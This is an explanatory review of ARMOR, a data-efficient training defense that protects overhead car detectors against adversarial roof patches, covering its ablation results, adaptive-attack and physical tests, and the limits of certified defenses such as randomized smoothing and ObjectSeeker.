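ARMOR, published in August 2026, is a defense against the car-roof patches that Du and colleagues tested in 2021. Wang and colleagues wanted a defense that works with little data, because an operator may have only a few hundred labeled images from a given site. They found that adversarial training on so few images was unstable and gave poor results even on clean images.

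They started from the idea that a detector should rely only on features that matter for recognizing a car. Earlier methods learned these features with a generative model, which can need about 10,000 images. ARMOR instead uses the boxes that people have already drawn around the cars, and trains in three phases:

1. Fine-tune the detector on ordinary images from the site.
2. Continue training on images in which everything outside the boxes is black and every car has a patch of random pixels in the middle.
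3. Add the images with their original backgrounds back to the training set, again with random patches on the cars.

The third phase corrects a shortcut available in the second, where a detector can succeed by drawing a box around anything that isn't black. Such a detector would raise false alarms all over the unaltered images it receives in use.

The main test used 843 video frames of one street, 780 for training and 63 for testing. The detector was YOLOv3, pretrained on another set of overhead car images. The table shows its results as Wang and colleagues add each part of the method. The transfer patch targets the original detector, and the defense-aware patch targets the detector in that row. Confidence is averaged over all cars, and average precision (AP) is on a scale from 0 to 1.

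| Training | Confidence, no patch | Confidence, transfer patch | Confidence, defense-aware patch | AP, no patch | AP, defense-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| With simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| With random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| With black backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
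| With third phase (ARMOR) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The black backgrounds made the largest difference, raising confidence under the defense-aware patch from 0.25 to 0.59. They also caused the false alarms that Wang and colleagues had expected, and AP on clean images fell to 0.64. The third phase restored AP while keeping the protection. On clean images, the full method lowered average confidence by 0.04 and did not lower AP.

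With fine-tuning and simulated weather, the defense-aware patch lowered average confidence to 0.14, but AP stayed at 0.95. AP depends on the order of the confidence scores, so the cars must still have scored higher than almost everything else in the image. An operator could have found most of them by lowering the confidence threshold far enough. ARMOR's advantage is therefore largest for a system with a fixed threshold of about 0.5. On a busier scene, a very low threshold would probably cause many false alarms.

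Wang and colleagues also tested three other defenses on the fine-tuned detector. PAD detects and masks patches, SHIELD uses JPEG compression, and randomized smoothing combines predictions from many noisy copies of an image. With these defenses, the detector's average confidence was between 0.31 and 0.48 under the transfer patch and at most 0.30 under the stronger one. The stronger patch targeted the fine-tuned detector but not the added defenses, so a fully adaptive attack might have lowered confidence further.

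Wang and colleagues tested ARMOR against several adaptive attacks. They changed the original attack in five ways, such as using a different optimizer or minimizing the average score instead of the highest. The resulting average confidence ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. The most effective change was starting the optimization from a random pattern instead of the transfer patch. They appear to have made the changes one at a time, so combining them might produce a stronger attack.

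Under the original defense-aware patch, ARMOR's confidence scores averaged 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the scores were normally distributed, the detector would miss about a quarter of the cars at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

ARMOR also helped in a second setting, drone video of a car park with 541 images, where average confidence under a defense-aware patch was 0.71 with ARMOR and 0.43 with fine-tuning alone. On the street images with simulated weather, ARMOR scored 0.54. With a much smaller detector, YOLOv11n, a patch computed on YOLOv3 did not lower ARMOR's score, but the attacker in that test had no access to the smaller detector.

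For the physical test, Wang and colleagues printed the transfer patch and attached it to car roofs on the street. Average confidence was 0.01 for the original detector, 0.38 after fine-tuning and 0.75 with ARMOR. They tested defense-aware patches, the hardest attacks on ARMOR, only in software.

ARMOR lowered detection confidence on clean images more in a test with motion blur. The researchers filmed palm-sized toy cars because driving real cars fast on a small street would have been dangerous. Without a patch, ARMOR's average confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the fine-tuned detector. With a patch, ARMOR's average was 0.59 and the fine-tuned detector's was 0.23. Wang and colleagues suspect that blur affects ARMOR more because it relies heavily on the car's own appearance, which blur changes.

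This explanation also fits ARMOR's result against patterns on the ground around a car, since a detector trained with black backgrounds presumably depends less on the ground. A ground pattern computed on the original detector left ARMOR's confidence at 0.78, compared with 0.21 to 0.66 for the other defenses. Wang and colleagues did not optimize a ground pattern against ARMOR, because that would have taken more than 600 times as much computation as a roof patch. Testing ARMOR on aircraft would also be useful, because patterns on the surrounding ground were the strongest attack there.

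They also looked for evidence of the mechanism in the detector's internal features. ARMOR's features varied along slightly fewer dimensions, 1.64 on average instead of 1.74. But both figures have a standard deviation of more than 0.5, so the difference only weakly supports their theory. The experiments that added one part at a time are much better evidence that the black backgrounds matter.

### Guarantees against any attack

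These tests can show only that particular attacks failed. A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's prediction for a given image. ARMOR, UAD-RS and DefenseNet have no such proof.

Randomized smoothing can provide one for classifiers. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label's true share under the noise is at least p, and p is more than half, then no perturbation smaller than

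r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and r limits the perturbation's L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, r is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32.

That guaranteed limit is small for a large image. Changing each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224-pixel color image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2, which is 38 times the limit. The classifier might still resist such an attack, but the proof does not cover it. A visible patch usually exceeds the limit too.

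Wang and colleagues say certified defenses are rare in object detection. They consider randomized smoothing impractical for this task because it can require running the detector thousands of times per video frame. In their test, smoothing also lowered average confidence to 0.46 when the cars carried only a random pattern.

ObjectSeeker, a certified defense from 2023, is designed to counter patches that hide objects. It runs the detector on copies of the image with different parts masked, so that at least one copy should show the object without the patch. According to Wang and colleagues, the method fails against large patches or several patches at once. An overhead image of a car park or airfield would be likely to contain several patches, since an attacker could put one on every vehicle or plane.
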